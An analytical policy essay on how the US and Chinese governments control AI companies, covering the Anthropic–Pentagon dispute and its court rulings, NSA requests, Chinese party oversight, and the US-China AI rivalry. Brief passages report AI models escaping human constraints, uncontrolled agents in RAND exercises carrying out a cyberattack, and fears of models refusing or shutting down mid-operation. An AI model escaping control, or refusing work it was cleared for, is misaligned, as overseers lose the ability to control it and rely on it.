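Private companies own the leading American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what to train, keep the weights and choose who may use the models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a threat assessment for the think tank CNAS, names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Founders and outside investors own most of these companies, although state funds have bought stakes in some.

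The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, while the European Union had less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of about 500 large computing clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gave the United States a similar share and China 15%. The Chinese figure is rough because the study covered only a minority of the world's clusters and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. The study also found that companies' share of AI computing power doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

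An American president governs the territory where most advanced AI runs but owns very little of that AI. China's leader could draw on much less computing power but has far more legal authority over the companies that run it.

Owning a model also gives a company less control once a government has a copy. Anthropic supplies American security agencies with special versions of its model Claude. After it delivers one to the Defense Department, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what officials ask it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for officials' use of Claude are only contract terms. The company can refuse to sign a contract or supply the next version, but it might never find out that someone had broken the rules.

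### The president's powers over AI companies

A president can influence AI companies by deciding what the government buys. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. In January 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract let the military use the product for "any lawful use". A company can refuse such a contract, but it could lose many other customers if the government also tells its contractors to avoid the company.

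Export controls let the government decide which foreigners get American chips, and Trump has repeatedly changed the terms without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The same controls could apply to AI models. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump's officials dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

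The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the law much more forcefully, by making Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He didn't carry out the threat, so it's still unclear whether a president can use the law to rewrite a company's terms.

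Emergency powers could give the government more control. If a president proclaims a threat of war, the Communications Act allows the government to close or take over wire communication facilities, which might include the networks that data centres depend on. Nobody has used this power on AI. Trump did declare an energy emergency in January 2025, partly because of new technology's demand for electricity, but that helps AI companies more than it restrains them. The nearest precedent for seizing an AI laboratory is Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court ruled unlawful in 1952. The court also ruled in February 2026 that an emergency law Trump had used to impose tariffs didn't authorise them.

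Presidents have less power to make a company's research secret. They can classify the government's own information, but usually not a private discovery. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapon designs, and officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Officials did this in 1978 to George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, but backed down after protests. No similar law clearly covers the weights of an AI model.

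Executive orders mainly tell federal agencies what to do, so a president who wants to bind a company usually needs some other law as well. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Building permits could be a less obvious source of power. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A government that could speed up or stall a project could therefore reward or punish its owner without passing a law. This is an inference from the economics, and they don't report any government doing it.

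### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of these powers began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these agencies use Claude for some purposes it forbade other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These are two of the uses that would most help a leader who wanted to rule without people's cooperation.

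In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department.

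Hegseth has a serious argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and a commander can't easily plan around software whose maker may object to the next operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the government's own lawyers usually interpret the law first.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February.

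The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with possible criminal consequences, if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that same day.

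The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior official. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic learned of the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

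The government kept working with the company in other ways. In April, White House officials talked with Amodei about Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had begun using it.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

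| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
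| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable because of the need to move quickly |
| Outcome | Label, government-wide ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Label upheld by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. But Lin didn't accept all of Anthropic's arguments. She found that the company hadn't shown a president lacks the authority to tell agencies to stop using a product, and she left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

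The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off remotely. But Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

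The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible, because a company can't interfere with a model it has already delivered but can train the next one to refuse more. Any supplier could do this, so blacklisting Anthropic doesn't solve the government's problem.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had intended the 2018 law to cover deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly limits how customers use its product.

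For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

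So far, the government has been able to punish Anthropic but not to make it give way. Without court protection, Anthropic expected the punishment to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But the Pentagon didn't need Anthropic to agree, because OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the ban. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A company's refusal protects the public much less when a competitor is willing to do the work. If only one company had AI good enough for the job, its refusal would matter more, but the government would also have a stronger reason to seize control of the company.

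### The NSA's request and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic could sue because Trump and Hegseth had announced their orders publicly. The government's other dealings with AI companies are harder to challenge because they happen in private.

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they might be able to with enough computing power (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Officials feared that China could steal the work.

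VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. They didn't mention a pause, and they warned that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

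VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This claim would matter more if true, but it needs confirmation because he doesn't name the models or his sources.

There are good reasons to keep a flaw in encryption secret until people can fix it, and VandeHei thinks the government handled this one well. But a company that depends on officials' goodwill may find it hard to refuse a private request. If it complies, a judge has no published order to review, and legislators and voters might not know that the government had stopped anything.

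Trump has put the same part of the government in charge of his AI policy task force. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the force is meant to consult consumers, religious groups, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. Consultation doesn't give a president control over AI, but an intelligence chief answers to the president and is used to working in secret.

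Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times article of 14 September 2026, whose headline reports Trump's view that a smart president is all that's needed to rein in AI. This approach offers no protection from a president who misuses AI, although a capable one might well handle a dangerous company better than a slow committee would. Every successor would also have the same control, whether or not they were smart.

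### How the Communist Party directs companies

The Chinese government requires companies to get approval before they release AI to the public. Remler describes a central registry of public AI products run by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers must submit documents and pass a broadly defined security assessment. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, AI must also reflect "socialist core values", and the authorities have access to training data and model parameters. American officials have no general power like this.

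A 2017 Chinese law also requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work, and since that year the party has made it a national priority to pass civilian technology to the armed forces. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party. A Chinese company seems very unlikely to sue the army over a contract, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

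The party's rules also call for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, so every large technology company has one. In private firms, these organisations often spend more time on political study and contact with officials than on business decisions. A state investor can be more intrusive. In 2021, a government-backed fund bought just 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint a director. In 2025, the state also created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which gives companies another reason to follow its priorities.

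Chinese officials sometimes override companies' commercial interests. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, although the firms wanted it. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app.

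China has no general AI law. The government included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In November 2026 the economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. A law could make officials' demands more predictable for companies, but it would do little to restrain the country's leader, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

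Remler's assessment relies heavily on laws and official plans, which are better evidence of what the party could do than of what it does. He wrote it to persuade Washington to take Chinese AI more seriously, and he concedes that practical problems slow the army's use of civilian technology. China also has at least seven competing developers that release powerful models for anyone to download. A leader who wanted sole possession of the best AI wouldn't normally allow that. Remler responds that the party is confident enough in its control to let the technology spread, and that it gains influence abroad when foreigners depend on it. That may be true today, but the party might become less willing to share the technology if its companies came close to AGI.

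### How much Xi decides himself

Xi Jinping sets the overall direction. He chairs the party commissions that oversee the internet and the armed forces, and he has called technology "the main arena of international competition". He has also intervened against individual companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market debut of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before it was due. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally, after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators.

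Most decisions about AI happen well below Xi, in ministries, local governments and companies. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund whose founder paid for its research. There's no public evidence that Xi approves training runs or has exclusive access to any models, but outsiders see very little of how the leadership works, so this isn't strong evidence that he doesn't. The Ant case suggests he could take over any decision he thought important enough, and no Chinese court or legislature would be likely to stop him.

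### What still limits the two leaders

Trump faces much more organised resistance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges and the main technology trade groups. The companies' engineers could also refuse to work for the government, at least until AI can replace them.

Courts have acted, but not always quickly. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her within about a month, but took six months to rule on the whole case. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case, because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Judges may be even more reluctant to interfere in a crisis over AGI, and a six-month delay could matter a great deal if AI were improving very fast.

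Congress and the states have resisted as well. Trump's allies supported a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a spending bill. California then passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress was less effective in the Anthropic dispute. The procurement law required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees, but he didn't say in his letters what milder measures he had considered.

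Models with published weights limit both governments' control of AI. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. A dissident or an opposition party could use such a model without permission. But the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and running many copies takes chips that a government can control.

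Other countries have less influence than their wealth would suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Europe and Asia have a stronger position in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make it harder for a US president to expand AI, but they couldn't quickly stop someone from using the computers already in the United States.

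### Which shifts have happened

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of government control than for others.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon penalised a company that limited military use of its AI | Court records, with an appeal continuing |
| China requires developers to get approval before public release | Published regulations |
| The NSA asked companies to pause cryptography research | Press reports, which the NSA disputes |
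| American officials secretly block unreleased models | One journalist's report, without named sources |
| Xi personally directs the leading developers | Occasional interventions, but no sign of routine control |
| Either leader can use frontier AI in place of officials and soldiers | None |

Both governments have more influence over AI companies than private ownership suggests. In China, this extends the way the party has long treated business. In the United States it's a bigger change, because the government tried to damage a leading domestic company for refusing a contract term. If the Washington ruling stands, later administrations could do the same to other suppliers.

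But neither leader has exclusive access to the best models, as far as anyone knows, and neither has merged the developers into a single national project. Either would be a much larger step towards the kind of personal rule that researchers fear. The Pentagon's insistence on fewer restrictions would make such steps easier for a president who wanted to take them, but it isn't proof that Trump does, since any military would prefer fewer limits on its equipment.

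### A power to block training

Some AI executives want the government to have more control. Months after the government tried to punish his company, Amodei proposed a law that would let it block training runs it considered too risky (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

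David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic could afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new company. Another objection is that the power to block training would concentrate control in the government. A president could approve a friendly company's models and delay a critic's on safety grounds. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the danger was real, since the evidence might be secret.

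The government may have such power even without Amodei's proposal, however. If VandeHei is right, officials already hold back models, with no published standards and no obvious way to appeal. A law could limit that power by requiring written reasons, deadlines and review by a judge who can see classified evidence. It could also give the decision to an agency outside the president's direct control, though the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss the leaders of several such agencies in 2025. Without limits like these, Amodei's proposal could make a dangerous training run less likely but also make it easier for a president to decide who gets to build AI.

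## Are the United States and China in a military race to AGI?

A president with the power to block dangerous training runs might hesitate to use it if China seemed about to overtake the United States. American officials often describe AI as a race with China, and some writers treat that race as a military one. Whether they are right depends on what both governments have done.

Two countries can compete hard over AI without being in an arms race. Five kinds of conduct help to tell the difference.

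| Conduct | Would suggest a military race to AGI | Would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aims | Leaders name AGI as a goal and military power as the reason | Plans concentrate on growth and everyday uses of AI |
| Spending | The state pays for AGI or takes over the chips to build it | Investors pay and expect a profit |
| Response to the rival | Each side speeds up, or obstructs the other, when the other advances | Each side follows its own plan |
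| Military adoption | Armed forces hurry to field the best models against each other | Armed forces buy AI as they buy other software |
| Willingness to limit | Both refuse limits even when they could check compliance | Both accept some limits |

Evidence that each country is responding to the other matters most, because two countries can buy weapons at the same time without racing. Military adoption of AI is weaker evidence, since armed forces adopt useful technology whether or not they are in a race.

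### How the idea of a race spread in Washington

Technology executives had been warning about China for years before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming research paper, repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American spies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

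Companies cited the threat of China to argue for very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The data company Scale AI and the military software company Palantir cited the threat to call for more Pentagon spending on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety-testing bill warned that it would help China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

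The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". That summer, the administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the country was in a race for global dominance. Trump has since said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

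Transformer makes a good case that companies spread the idea of a race and profited from it, but it's harder to show that officials wouldn't have believed it without them. In 2017, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence officials noticed at once. Some of the executives probably believed the idea themselves.

American officials have also disagreed about how the race would end. Several of Joe Biden's advisers thought that the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which would make the race a contest for customers. Trump has recently been calling AI "super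 intelligence," but he uses the phrase for AI in general, so it doesn't show that he has changed the goal.

### What China says it wants

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) examines whether China is pursuing AGI by considering four interpretations of what is happening there. It concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for AI developers in China that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

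The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is mainly about using AI throughout industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may only have in mind a system with many applications.

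The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that it will come from giving language models ever more computing power, which is the usual American approach. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Americans who look only at China's chips and language models could therefore underrate its pursuit of AGI.

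According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. So China has a declared military aim for AI, but its main civilian plans don't call for achieving it through AGI.

Some people close to the Chinese leadership may be starting to take superintelligence more seriously. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

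A single essay doesn't establish Chinese policy, but if China's leaders came to share its view, they would have more reason both to want limits on AI and to fear an American lead. Burdette and Demelash judge that war over AGI is unlikely, partly because leaders doubt that AI will bring sudden, decisive power, but the essay suggests that this doubt may be fading in Beijing.

### What CNAS recommends if China gets close

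CNAS recommends a scenario exercise to examine "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI, but it does not recommend intervening. The report's author has separately discussed strikes on Chinese data centres as a possible American response to a surprise breakthrough, and some press accounts conflated the two. A Chinese official who read that a Washington think tank had recommended bombing Chinese data centres would have good reason to hide or protect them.

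The report recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI, raise the technology in talks with China, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal it if China builds it first. It predicts that neither country will become dominant just by building AGI, because the system would still have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A government that accepted this would have less reason to attack and more time to copy the winner's system.

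### Who pays

Private money pays for most AI development in both countries, and there is far more of it in the United States. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer. The Pentagon's request for AI spending more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but only to $1.8 billion, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

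Anthropic says the Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. China's major chip programmes began years before the United States restricted exports, so those restrictions can't have prompted them. Neither government is known to have gathered its country's computing power into a state project to build AGI, although outsiders could miss a secret one. A large secret project would be especially hard for China, whose developers already complain that they don't have enough chips.

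The spending therefore looks much more like a commercial contest than the Manhattan Project did. The two countries could still be in a military race, because a government may not need to pay for a technology with military uses if investors already are.

### Chips, copying and export controls

The clearest pattern of action and reaction is in trade. In October 2022 Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, which many Americans took as proof that China was close behind. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the day of the release. R1 is very unlikely to have caused that decision, but Sacks then cited it as proof that the decision was right, an example of how fear of China can be used to justify policies that an administration already wanted.

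Trump's chip policy has been less consistent than his talk of a race. He allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue, which would be a strange way to treat an enemy in an arms race. Sacks has defended such sales by arguing that it's better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply.

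On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. It also restricted Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad, which had let them use chips they couldn't legally import.

On 8 September three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers do it routinely and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

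Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was only one of several reasons. If the official is right, blocking distillation could lengthen the American lead considerably. If the other two are right, China would stay fairly close anyway, and Washington would have antagonised it for a small gain.

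China is now preparing restrictions too. Its October draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

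Both governments thus treat AI partly as something to keep from the other, so far mostly by obstructing each other's companies. Countries can do this as part of an arms race, but they also do it to protect their industries, and the measures alone don't show which motive is stronger.

### AI in the war with Iran

The American armed forces already use frontier AI in combat. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

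Responsibility for the strike remains disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although Trump had ordered agencies the day before the war began to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

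The episode is strong evidence that the United States will use frontier models in war before anyone has established how reliable they are. It is weaker evidence of a race with China, because the enemy was Iran and Maven is a targeting system, not AGI. But Chinese planners will have noticed how many targets it helped American forces hit in a day, and could well decide they need something similar.

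China's army is also buying commercial AI. Anthropic reports that the army has acquired DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic expects that any government that controls a new military capability will be able to field it within weeks. That seems too soon for weapons, which armies have to build and test, but it may be right for hacking.

According to press reports, Iran attacked data centres in Gulf states during the war. If so, a government under attack was willing to strike commercial ones. This supports Mueller's warning about data centres but not the idea that countries would attack them in peacetime. Iran also had much less to lose than China or the United States would.

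### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The leaders of the United States and China met three times in 2026 and talked about AI each time. In Beijing in May, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials favoured the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it gives Chinese officials cause to say little.

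The first AI talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi then visited Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the trip had produced no formal AI agreement, but later that night the White House published a list of results that included a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

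China published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue" and promises the next one "in November 2026". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, but the Chinese government didn't use it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how easily the two sides can describe the same understanding differently.

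The incident channel could keep the United States from blaming China for an attack it didn't launch. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, AI agents outside anyone's control carried out a cyberattack, and players who suspected China wanted to treat it as an act of war. With a working channel, Beijing could quickly deny involvement and offer help, though the American government would still need some reason to believe the denial. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and for hackers who don't work for any government, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

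The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That may be at least as useful, because a crisis that begins with AI could soon involve ships and aircraft.

None of this limits what either country can build. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release. Sharing those methods could make both countries' AI safer without requiring either to slow down, which is probably why it was easier to agree on. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

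At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, doesn't mention the more specific promise about military operations that Bessent described the next day. China may have made that promise, but it would be hard to hold Beijing to it when only the American side has described it.

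It isn't clear whether the dialogue met again by December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the leaders discussed AI there, but Xinhua's account mentions no separate session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, says the next session was due that month but doesn't report that it took place. Abiri argues that reporting incidents helps only once something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

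The friendliness also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Patell and Guest would call this a type-shift problem, since a promise based on a personal friendship may not outlast either leader's time in office. Trade disputes could end the friendliness sooner. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules would test the truce. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

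### Arms race, commercial contest or self-fulfilling prophecy

People who see an arms race can point out that the two countries could be in one even if neither government has an official AGI programme. AI has so many military uses that better general models make an army stronger, whoever pays for them. Both armies are buying commercial models, and the American government restricts chips largely because it fears what China's army would do with them. A country that waited for its rival to announce a military AGI project might therefore respond too late. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

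This is a good argument for taking the military consequences seriously, but it makes "arms race" cover almost any competition in a useful technology. By the same reasoning, countries that competed to build better computers in the 1990s were in an arms race. The term is more useful if it applies only when governments build up their forces in response to each other.

Some evidence suggests that the contest is commercial rather than military. Trump lets American companies sell advanced chips to China. Chinese developers have published the weights of powerful models, which American companies can download and run, whereas no country gives its rival the designs of its best weapons. Anthropic thinks that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, and if they do, the published models will be weaker evidence. American companies would also compete fiercely if China had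 no AI industry, because their closest rivals are other American companies.

Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the Transformer article, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become true. If American leaders act as though China is racing to AGI, China may conclude that it has to race too. The article cites one piece of evidence that this is happening, a remark by a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out in 2025. The participant said that the plan's talk of global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

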